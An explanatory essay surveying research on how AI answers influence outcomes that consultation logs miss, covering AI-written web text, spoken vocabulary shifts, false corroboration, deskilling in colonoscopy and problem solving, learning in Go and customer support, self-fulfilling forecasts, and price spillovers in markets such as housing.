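*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages in August 2026 were written or edited by AI, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The researchers ran an AI-text detector on a sample of pages, then corrected for the detector's errors and the make-up of the sample. The figure is not a lower bound, so the true share could be smaller. The share has been growing faster each year.

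None of these figures measures how far AI answers have spread. They include a web page whose author came up with every idea and used an AI to tidy the prose, but they would omit the newspaper story about truancy if the journalist wrote it unaided, even though its main claim came from an AI.

### AI words in unscripted speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of influence that no log records, because people can't paste an AI's words into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous speech. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other words that matched the word's usage trend before ChatGPT's release.

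In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Use of 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most also increased. These figures are estimates of the release's effect, not lower bounds. Use of "delve" later fell to 15% below the control, as more people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

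Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

A smaller study found a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant overall change. But six of the 20, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise, so the 23% figure isn't a lower bound on AI's influence.

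The synthetic controls and the experiment are fairly strong evidence that people pick up words from AI and use them when they aren't querying it. They don't show that the words reach people who never use AI, because many podcast speakers may use it every day.

A change in wording also doesn't show that any outcome changed. A podcast host who says "delve" instead of "explore" may hold the same opinions and make the same decisions as before. We can't tell from the 18% figure for consumer complaints whether banks paid more compensation, a question that Liang and colleagues leave to further research. They do cite a study of job advertisements that measured outcomes. Employers who had an AI write the first draft may have received more applications, but they were less likely to hire anyone. The researchers needed hiring data as well as the text of the advertisements to find this out.

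AI can also influence outcomes without anyone using the words it favours. A principal who reads the truancy headline might hire an attendance officer, and more students might graduate as a result. The share of text with AI wording is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of outcomes that AI has influenced.

### One claim that looks like several

The developer's web crawl now includes reports from a state agency, a newspaper and a charity that all seem to agree about truancy. This is false corroboration, in which one claim returns as several apparently independent reports. A model that treats each report as separate evidence will become overconfident in the claim.

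*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model should count evidence that several reports may repeat. It calls a single underlying observation an evidence root. A report can introduce a new root, relay roots from earlier reports, or do both. To work out what a set of reports implies, the model should count each distinct root once, however many reports repeat it.

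One of their sample problems is to judge whether a valve is open. The prior probability that it is open is 0.65, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Ava measures the valve and finds it open. She has been right eight times before and wrong twice. If we start with no opinion about her accuracy, this record makes her measurement (8 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 3 times as likely to be right as wrong, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds.

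Cleo then reads Ava's report and repeats it without checking the valve, so the repetition should add nothing. Ben has been right five times and wrong once, so a measurement of his own would also add ln(6/2) = 1.10.

| Reports that the valve is open | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Ava measures | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| Ava measures, Cleo repeats | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| Ava measures, Ben measures | 2.82 | 0.94 |

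A reader who mistook Cleo's report for another measurement as good as Ava's would also arrive at 0.94. That would be right if Ben had measured the valve, but Cleo has only repeated Ava's result. With three such repeats, the reader would reach 0.99 from one measurement. Even a real second measurement by Ava should count for slightly less than Ben's, because any fault in her method could affect both of her measurements.

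An AI's forecast is an inference from evidence, not a measurement. If the AI based its 62% forecast on graduation records already in the developer's training data, the agency's summary, the news story and the brief add no new evidence. The developer's next model should be no more confident in that figure after training on all three.

### Training a model to count evidence once

Huang and colleagues trained language models to follow this rule. They generated 4,000 invented problems like the one about the valve and wrote several versions of each. One version might have only the original report, while others added relays, a new measurement or both. They measured the model's belief as a log-odds, the difference between the scores it gave to YES and NO as its next word.

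The comparison models were trained in an ordinary way, on the correct probability for each of seven versions of a prompt separately. The new method used the same seven targets but also penalized inconsistency between versions. The model was penalized if its log-odds changed when a prompt gained only relays or when the reports were reordered. It was also penalized if a new measurement didn't change the log-odds by the correct amount, whether or not relays had come before it.

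They tested two models with about four billion parameters each, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and trained each three times with each method. The main test used 800 new problems with changes such as unfamiliar subjects and longer chains of relays. The typical error in the response to new evidence fell 41% for Qwen, from 0.68 to 0.40, and 44% for Phi, from 0.75 to 0.41.

A separate test measured how far the models' log-odds drifted after eight relays of an old report, which should not have moved them at all. The average drift fell by 91% for Qwen (from 1.01 to 0.09) and by 89% for Phi (from 1.11 to 0.12). With ordinary training, the eight relays had moved the models about as much as Ben's measurement should.

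A model could also reduce its drift by ignoring every new report, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in which the same person reported the same result, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. The models with ordinary training showed only about 3% and 7% of the correct difference between the two. The new method raised this to 78% and 77%, and the models still responded to new measurements about as accurately as before.

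They also simulated a feedback loop in which people repeated the AI's reports more often when the AI was more confident. After three rounds, average drift and errors were 65–77% lower for Qwen and 79–91% lower for Phi than with ordinary training. But a formula set how often the simulated people repeated a report, and real people may behave differently.

The method worked less well on problems with prior probabilities and track records outside the training range. On these problems, the error in responding to new evidence fell by only 11% and 14%, and the models' probabilities became slightly less accurate. The new method also used 13 versions of each problem in training, compared with seven for the ordinary method, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra versions.

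A more basic limitation is that the models never had to work out where a report came from, because each prompt stated which earlier reports a person had read and whether they had made a new measurement. Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when this information is missing or wrong. In the truancy case, a model could use the citations to trace the news story and the brief to the agency's summary. It could then correctly count the three documents as one piece of evidence, but it might still treat the 62% as the agency's own count of its students, because none of the documents mentions the AI.

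## How can AI answers change an outcome when nobody involved consulted the AI?

The principal who acted on the truancy headline had read a version of the AI's claim. AI answers can also change a decision when no such claim reaches the person making it, even though a consultation tag of "no" is accurate. People may have learned something from earlier answers, or lost a skill by relying on them, and this can carry over into work they do without the AI. They may also have to deal with the results of a decision that someone else made with the AI's help.

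Carry-over is interference even when only one person is involved, because a unit is a record rather than a person. If using an AI on Monday's patient makes a doctor examine Tuesday's patient differently, a consultation on one unit has affected the outcome of another.

### Solving problems after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people that tested whether using AI affects later work done without it. In the largest experiment, 667 online participants first solved three easy fraction problems unaided. One group then worked on 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the control group did the same problems alone. The researchers had already given the AI the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". Everyone then did three final problems without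 AI. People who had used the sidebar group's set-up solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that earlier access to the AI changed later results. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it is less reliable because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the AI helped weaker participants pass that check. In the larger experiment, they screened participants on the unaided problems instead and excluded similar shares of both groups.

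How people used the AI may also matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The control group also had more practice at solving fractions alone, which may explain much of the gap. That would still be an effect of giving the other group an AI. We can't tell from the experiment how long the effect lasts, because each session took about 15 minutes. The participants also had little at stake, since their pay did not depend on correct answers.

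### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medical records offer evidence from people with much more experience and more at stake. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that adopted such a system in late 2021. After that, the clinics used the AI only on some days.

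The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in roughly the three months before adoption and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The study also reports results for the days when the AI was on:

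| Colonoscopies | Tag | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After adoption, AI off | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After adoption, AI on | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

A developer who had only the later records would see an adenoma detection rate 2.9 points higher in tagged procedures than in untagged ones, although a gap that small could be chance. But the rate across all 1,382 later procedures was 24.0%, more than four points lower than before adoption. If the AI caused the fall in unaided detection, the later untagged records understate by six points the rate doctors would have achieved without any AI answers, and the AI appears helpful even though overall detection fell.

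Budzyń and colleagues raise the same problem for randomised trials. A meta-analysis of 20 trials found that AI increased the detection rate by 8.1 points. If doctors in those trials had come to rely on the AI, they may have done worse than usual on the comparison group, whom they examined without it, and this would account for part of the increase.

Missed adenomas also create misleading training data. When a doctor overlooks a patient's adenoma, the records show that none was found. A model trained on those records could learn that similar patients are healthy.

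There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures nearly doubled, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The two clinics with the highest detection rates before adoption saw the largest falls, as we would expect if their earlier rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

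*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI held steady overall in the three years after a single centre installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the findings reassuring but noted that some members of the study team had helped develop the AI system.

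The detection rate may also be too crude a measure. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggested that the AI might draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the detection rate could stay steady even as what doctors find changes.

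A larger American study used a better comparison for estimating total influence. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that had not yet received them. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the devices were available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the other facilities. Because the control facilities had no devices, their doctors were less likely to have changed their habits by using one. But the comparison does not separate the AI's immediate help from any carry-over to colonoscopies done without it, and Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' own skills remains undetermined.

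Carry-over in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven, and the six-point Polish decline should not serve as an estimate of its usual size.

### Customer support during outages

Carry-over can also be helpful. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company, where an assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and the researchers used these outages to see how people worked without it.

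Chats took about 10–15% less time when the AI assistant was working than before the company introduced it. During large outages, workers who had been using the assistant still finished their chats about 15–25% faster than before its introduction. Workers who lost it a month after they first received it were little faster than they had been originally, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. This is consistent with workers gradually learning from the assistant's suggestions.

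Workers who followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages, while those who often ignored them were not. This difference suggests that workers learned from the suggestions. But workers chose whether to follow them, and the keener ones might have learned faster from any kind of training.

Read literally, the figures also imply that people worked faster without the AI than with it. More likely, the outage estimates are imprecise or customers happened to bring different problems during outages, both of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention as possibilities. They also had no data on whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so the outage results are evidence only of changed behaviour. A shorter chat could mean either a quicker solution or a less thorough one.

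Outages were rare, but even on normal days the assistant offered no suggestions in 30–40% of chats. A company that tagged only the chats in which a suggestion appeared would treat the rest as work done without AI. Many of those chats would be handled by people who had spent months learning from the assistant.

### Go players who can't use AI during a match

Professional players of the board game Go train with AI programs but may not use them in matches. Every move in a professional match should therefore have a truthful "no" tag for AI consultation. Archives hold the moves from decades of matches.

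*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. It used a strong program, Leela Zero, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points per move before February 2017, when the first program stronger than the best professionals became publicly available. Afterwards it was 0.756 points smaller, an improvement of about 30%. Players also chose Leela Zero's best move more often.

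The timing makes it likely that players learned from AI, but other things could have changed in the same years. Choi and colleagues had no data on which players trained with the programs, so they compared players younger than 27 with older ones, expecting the younger group to use AI more. The younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older group. Some of the older players probably used AI too, so this comparison would tend to understate AI's effect.

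Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a different program to judge 5.8 million moves from a much longer period, 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The long flat period makes it less likely that the later rise merely continued an old trend.

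To check whether players had simply memorised the AI's moves, Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the AI's first choice. These moves also improved, as did those that players made just after an opponent departed from the AI's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would be of little use. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in their games.

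Comparing decisions with an AI's answers is an unreliable way to find unlogged influence. In Go, it would miss the improvement these results show in moves that differ from the AI's. It would also count many moves that AI did not influence, since strong players often found the best move long before 2016. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, now matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. Without a comparison from before he trained with AI, we can't tell from that figure how much he learned from it.

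The Go studies measure the quality of decisions, not the number of wins. Every game has one winner and one loser, however well both sides play. If a player improves by training with an AI and therefore beats an opponent who has never used one, the AI has affected the opponent's record too.

More detailed logs would help measure carry-over from earlier AI use. A clinic could record how often each doctor had used the AI in the past year, as well as whether it was on for a particular patient. An analyst could then compare doctors with different histories. But the comparison becomes harder as use spreads, and once every doctor has trained with AI, there are no doctors without that experience to compare them with. A doctor's history also doesn't record influence that comes through other people's decisions.

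### When someone else uses the AI

Car navigation is an example of influence through other people's decisions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster, many drivers take it, and it becomes congested. Someone who lives on that road and has never used the system now takes longer to get home. The resident's journey is correctly tagged "no" for consultation, but the system's answers caused the delay.

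Hospitals have a similar problem when the treatment that one model prompts changes the data used to train another. In a study published in 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated this using 130,000 critical-care admissions from health systems in New York and Boston (Belli, 2023, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*). With models that predicted acute kidney injury and death, they simulated retraining a model after it had been in use, building a new model after another was already in use, and using two models at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers found that such models could impair both their own performance and that of other models.

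Consultation tags work especially poorly when a new model is built after another is already in use. Suppose a kidney model warns doctors about a patient, they treat the patient early, and the patient survives. The hospital later trains a new model to predict deaths. That model may underestimate the danger of this patient's test results, just as the retrained model in the school example underestimated the risk of weak marks. If the hospital tags only consultations of the new model, every earlier record will correctly be tagged "no" because the new model didn't exist yet, even though the kidney model influenced this patient's treatment.

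The error can also go in the other direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a prediction that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A later model trained without this information would overestimate the danger.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urged health systems to track the people affected by machine-learning predictions. If hospitals logged every model's predictions, they could mark the patient whom the kidney model helped, but they would still miss a patient in the next bed who waited longer because staff were responding to the kidney warning. The simulation is an early demonstration that these effects could damage later models, but it does not measure the damage in any real hospital.

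### How a forecast can affect someone who never sees it

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, give a mathematical account of how forecasts work through other people's choices. In their model, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a shared project. Everyone starts with an amount B, and contributing costs a fraction c of it. If enough people contribute, everyone keeps the rest. If too few do, each person loses B with probability r. The expected payoffs are:

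| | Enough people contribute | Too few contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Person contributes | B − cB | (1 − r)B − cB |
| Person does not contribute | B | (1 − r)B |

The forecast is not part of these payoffs and affects them only because people use it to guess what the others will do. When c is smaller than r, a person who believes the forecast and cares only about the payoff will contribute only when the group is exactly one contributor short.

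Suppose ten farmers share a flood bank that needs five people to repair it. An AI forecasts which farmers will help, and they all believe it. If it names exactly five, each of the five sees that the repair will fail without them, so they all turn up. The other five see that they aren't needed and stay at home, so the forecast comes true and the bank holds.

If the AI forecasts that seven named farmers will help repair the bank, each of the seven expects the other six to come and stays at home. The remaining three also leave it to others, so nobody repairs the bank. The developer then retrains the AI on what happened, and it next forecasts that nobody will help. Each farmer now sees that working alone would be useless, so nobody turns up and the forecast is accurate from then on.

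A forecast of four volunteers only delays this result. Each of the other six farmers believes one more person is needed, so all six turn up, while the original four stay at home. The retrained AI then forecasts six volunteers. Each farmer decides enough others will come, so nobody comes next time.

In this example, the repairs continue only if the first forecast names exactly five people. If the AI first guesses at random with even odds for each farmer, the chance of that is 252 in 1,024, or about 25%. With 100 farmers and a threshold of 50, it is about 8%. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone's choice in a group affects everyone else, repeatedly retraining for accuracy can, with high probability, lead to the outcome with the lowest welfare.

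Suppose a retired teacher lives behind the flood bank, has no part in the repairs, and has never heard of the forecasts. If the farmers stop repairing the bank and the teacher's house floods, the record of that flood will have a truthful "no" tag.

The example assumes that the farmers trust the AI completely and act only in their own interest. Góis and colleagues also consider people who lose trust in forecasts that turn out to be wrong. That loss of trust limits the harm from inaccurate forecasts, but not from the forecast that nobody will help, because that one keeps coming true. The researchers also show in simulations that a predictor designed with welfare in mind can achieve more cooperation, though its forecasts are somewhat less accurate. This work shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often real groups behave this way.

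### Records that never appear

Some AI influence leaves no record to tag. Fybish and Susnjak mention banks that use predictive models to decide who gets a loan. The bank later learns whether approved applicants repaid, but it can't learn whether the rejected ones would have, even if it tags every approved loan.

AI use can keep answers off public forums. Suppose a programmer asks an AI about an error message instead of posting the question on a forum. The AI solves the problem, so nobody writes a public answer. Another programmer, who never uses AI, later searches for the same error and finds nothing. The AI company may have a log of the original question, but the forum has no post that anyone could tag.

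Missing posts can also make the remaining ones misleading. In an invented example, a forum receives 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones each year. Its members answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 780 of the 1,000. People then start taking 500 of the easy questions to an AI. The members now answer 180 easy questions and 150 hard ones, or 330 of 500. The forum's answer rate has fallen from 78% to 66%, although its members are as likely as before to answer an easy or a hard question. Every remaining question could have a correct "no" tag, and a developer who relied on those tags might conclude that the members had become less helpful. The forum has also lost 450 answers that other people could have read and a later AI could have learned from.

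A company's own records can lose original work in the same way. In the customer-support study, the best workers followed the AI's suggestions more and more closely, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the AI may be worse at solving new problems. They also found that the chats of high- and low-skilled workers became more alike after the company introduced the AI, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Changes in what customers asked about could explain some of this increase.

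The predicted decline had not appeared by the end of the study. Workers who started with later versions of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones.

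## What happens when an answer moves a market price?

Many kinds of indirect influence weaken with distance. A school in another country may never hear about a truancy headline, so its records could show what happens without the AI's advice. A price change leaves no unaffected group to compare against, because everyone who buys or sells the same product at the same time faces the same price. If AI answers have moved that price, no buyer's record shows what would have happened at the old one.

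This kind of interference is common outside AI. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Kuang and Wager, 2024) cites research on a cash-transfer programme for families in the Philippines. The programme changed the local price of eggs and other perishable protein-rich foods, which affected the health of children in families not eligible for the money.

### One price for every buyer

In a hypothetical market, each buyer wants 10 − p units of a product at price p, and a buyer who consults an AI wants 2 more. Sellers supply p units per buyer, and a share s of buyers consult the AI. Average demand is therefore 10 − p + 2s, which equals supply when p = 5 + s.

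At that price, buyers who consulted the AI each purchase 7 − s units, and the others each purchase 5 − s. The tag contrast is 2 for any s. But if everyone consulted the AI instead of no one, the price would rise from 5 to 6 and each buyer's purchases would rise from 5 units to 6. The total effect on purchases is only 1, because the higher price cancels half of the extra demand.

When 40% of buyers consult the AI, the price is 5.40 and an untagged buyer purchases 4.6 units. A developer who treated the untagged records as the no-answer baseline would underestimate purchases by 0.4 units and overestimate the price by 0.40. The price error is especially hard to find because tagged and untagged buyers pay the same amount, so comparing them would suggest that the AI had no effect on the price.

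The size of the total effect also depends on the sellers, whose behaviour doesn't change the tag contrast at all. Here are three versions of the market, each with 40% of buyers consulting the AI:

| Sellers' behaviour | Price | Untagged purchases | Tagged purchases | Tag contrast | Total effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply p units per buyer | 5.40 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply 5 units per buyer at any price | 5.80 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2 | 0 |
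| Supply any amount at a price of 5 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row could describe tickets for a concert hall with a fixed number of seats, where the AI's recommendation changes who gets a seat and what everyone pays.

### When the contrast has the wrong sign

Advice can help the suppliers who use it earn more than their competitors, yet leave all suppliers earning less than before. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) shows how this happens when demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers purchase only a little more when the price falls. If some suppliers become more productive, they earn more than the others, but their extra output lowers the price for all of them. If every supplier becomes more productive, they may all earn less.

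Suppose each farm in a region harvests one tonne of grain and sells it for $100. An AI's advice raises a farm's harvest by 10%, and the price per tonne is $100 divided by the square of the average harvest. If half the farms follow the advice, the average harvest is 1.05 tonnes and the price falls to $90.70. Farms that followed the advice earn $99.77 and the others earn $90.70, so the tag contrast is about +$9. If all the farms follow it, the price falls to $82.64 and each farm earns $90.91 instead of the original $100, so the total effect is about −$9.

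A smaller trial would not solve the problem. If one farm in 10,000 followed the advice, the price would barely move and that farm would earn almost 10% more. This would be a good estimate of the benefit to a single farm, but not of the effect of the advice spreading. Minton and Mulligan find that the smaller the treated share of a market, the less informative such comparisons are about the effect of treating the whole market.

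They also say the records can help when distance or transport costs partly separate one group of sellers from another. Changes in one place then have a weaker effect on prices elsewhere, so an analyst can compare sellers at several distances from the farms that followed the advice. This doesn't work for a product with a single worldwide price, such as a company's shares.

### The missing intercept

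Economists have a name for the influence that disappears from these comparisons. In the market where 40% of buyers consult the AI, the records fit the equation

purchases = 4.6 + 2 × tag,

where the tag is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The slope of 2 is the tag contrast. The intercept of 4.6 combines the baseline of 5 with the 0.4 units that each buyer gave up because of the higher price. The same records could come from a market where the baseline was 4.6 and the AI had no effect on the price.

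Christian Wolf calls this the "missing intercept" in a 2023 paper of that name about government payments to households. Researchers can compare the spending of households that received more money with the spending of those that received less. But this comparison leaves out changes that the extra spending may cause in prices and incomes throughout the economy, including for households that received nothing.

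Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives an example from the labour market. If factory workers lose their jobs and look for work in services, they push down wages there. A researcher who uses service workers as the comparison group will then understate the harm to factory workers, because the service workers have lost out too. The regression correctly estimates the gap between the groups, but the loss they share is included in the intercept.

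In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf recovers the shared change using evidence from a different event. He gives conditions under which the economy adjusts to extra private spending exactly as it does to extra government spending. Economists have estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which national output rises for each extra dollar the government spends. Under Wolf's conditions, a multiplier of about one suggests that the shared change is close to zero. He applies this method to the 2008 tax rebates for American households.

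Something similar could work in the invented market. Suppose a hospital once placed an order equal to 0.8 units per buyer, after which the price rose by 0.40 and the other buyers each purchased 0.4 fewer units. The AI's answers also add 0.8 units per buyer to demand, because 40% of buyers each want 2 more. If the market responds to both kinds of demand the same way, the AI must also have reduced each untagged buyer's purchases by 0.4. Adding this to 4.6 gives the correct baseline of 5.

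However, the two kinds of demand might not be equivalent. An AI could also advise the sellers, or make buyers more sensitive to price by helping them find alternatives, and a hospital's order would do neither. The method also needs a suitable past event for each market, so it would be feasible for a few important products but not for everything people ask a chatbot about.

Minton and Mulligan add that the missing intercept covers only the spillover at the current level of treatment. That is enough for a developer to correct untagged records, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone used the AI.

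### Finding the price effect with small random discounts

Munro and colleagues offer a way to estimate the shared change without relying on a past event. In their experiment, people in the same market face slightly different prices, which provides the variation that ordinary records lack.

The model describes a market with many participants, none of whom is big enough to move the price alone. Prices adjust until supply and demand approximately balance. The analyst can observe these prices and what participants buy and sell. The central assumption is that one person's treatment affects someone else's outcome only through prices. A person's outcome can then be written as y_i(z_i, p) instead of y_i(z_1, ..., z_n), so the analyst needs to know only that person's own consultation and the market price, not everyone else's consultations.

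The direct effect is then measured at the current price, and the indirect effect is the total effect of one extra consultation on all the other participants. In the invented market with 1,000 buyers, one more consultation raises the price by 0.001, so each of the other 999 buys 0.001 fewer units. Each change is too small to notice, but together they reduce purchases by about one unit, which offsets about half of the direct effect of 2.

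An ordinary randomised experiment gives a good estimate of the direct effect. To find the indirect effect, the analyst also needs to know how people respond to prices. With a single product, the formula is

indirect effect = −(a / b) × c,

where a is the change in average purchases when the price rises by 1, b is the change in net demand (demand minus supply), and c is the effect of a consultation on net demand at a fixed price.

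The experiment estimates a and b by adding a small random surcharge or discount to each participant's price. Suppose the market price is 5.40 and the surcharge or discount is 0.05. Buyers at 5.45 purchase 0.1 fewer units than buyers at 5.35, so a = −1. Sellers at the higher price supply 0.1 more units, so demand minus supply falls by 0.2 and b = −2. A consultation adds 2 units to demand and doesn't affect supply, so c = 2. The indirect effect is −(−1 / −2) × 2 = −1. Adding the direct effect of 2 gives 1, which matches the total effect.

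The surcharges and discounts average to zero, so they barely change the market price. But small price changes produce small responses, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in purchases. The estimate of the indirect effect is therefore less precise than that of the direct effect.

Adding the two effects shows what would happen if everyone became slightly more likely to consult the AI. In most markets, this sum will not exactly equal the total effect. It does in the invented market because supply and demand are both straight lines. Munro and colleagues say that the total effect cannot be estimated from a single market without further assumptions, because it depends on how people would behave at prices far from those in the experiment. The no-answer baseline has the same problem once AI use is widespread. A company would have to guess much less if it ran the experiment while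 few people used its AI.

An early version of the paper tested the method on a simulated market for freelance work. Among freelancers who could profit from a second job, reminders to take one raised the share who did from 30% to 70%. At a fixed market price, a reminder raised a freelancer's revenue by an estimated 0.227, where prices ranged from 1 to 2. But the extra work lowered the price of freelance labour, and this indirect effect was −0.173. An ordinary experiment would have overestimated the total effect more than threefold.

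Across 10,000 simulated experiments with 2,000 people each, the 95% confidence intervals for both effects contained the true value about 95% of the time. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did by design in the simulation.

### Which AI providers could run this experiment?

An online retailer with its own AI shopping assistant could meet most of the requirements. It knows what people buy and at what price, and it could offer the assistant to a random half of its customers. It might also be able to vary prices. Munro and colleagues note that online marketplaces already use random coupons, discounts and bonuses to learn how people respond.

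The company behind a general-purpose chatbot is in a much weaker position because it doesn't run the markets for flats, flights and shares, though its answers may affect prices there. It can log a question about a flat without learning whether the person made an offer, and it can't change the asking price.

A stockbroker with an AI assistant would fall in between. The broker could randomly vary its commission, which changes what a customer pays for a share. But a customer may take a rising share price, unlike a higher commission, as a sign that other investors have good news. The experiment might therefore misestimate how traders respond to market prices.

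Even the retailer would struggle to ensure that its answers affect other customers only through prices. Munro and colleagues contrast a subsidy, which a seller may be unable to share, with information, which people can pass on to their friends. AI answers are information, so if a customer tells a friend what the assistant recommended, the friend's purchases may change even though the price has not. The experiment would estimate only the influence that came through the price.

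Other experiments suit particular kinds of market. Bajari, Burdick and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple Randomization Designs*, propose randomising pairs of buyers and sellers. For example, an assistant might recommend a certain seller to some buyers and not to others. The analyst would then compare three groups of pairs without a recommendation: those where the assistant recommended the seller to other buyers, those where it recommended other sellers to the buyer, and those where it did neither. Differences between the groups are evidence of spillovers. A price rise that affected every pair equally would still cancel out of these comparisons.

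In some markets, a central system allocates places by fixed rules, as when a city assigns students to schools from their ranked choices. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, shows that for one class of these systems an analyst can estimate the total effect from a single market by rerunning the allocation in modified form. This is possible because the rules are known, but no one has an equivalent set of rules for house prices.

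### Zillow's estimates and the price of a home

The best evidence that a published prediction can change prices comes from the American housing market. The property website Zillow publishes automated estimates of value, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. A seller can see the Zestimate before choosing an asking price, and buyers see it just below that price on the listing.

*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021. To test whether Zillow's price estimates, called Zestimates, influenced prices, the researchers used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019. The updates suddenly changed the estimates for most homes, although the homes themselves had not changed. Simply comparing Zestimates with prices would not have shown influence, because a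 good estimate should be close to the price anyway.

They found that a 1% higher Zestimate led sellers to ask for 0.733% more. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, where the method is most reliable, the increase was 0.579%. These results imply that sellers would ask about 6–7% more for a home that Zillow overvalued by 10%.

The estimate also affected buyers, though much less. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. This figure is less certain because it comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 0.16%.

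Zillow then uses asking prices and sale prices to update its estimates for the same home and similar ones nearby. A neighbour who consults a Zestimate could therefore change the estimate for a home whose owner has never visited the website, and a buyer might later see the changed estimate.

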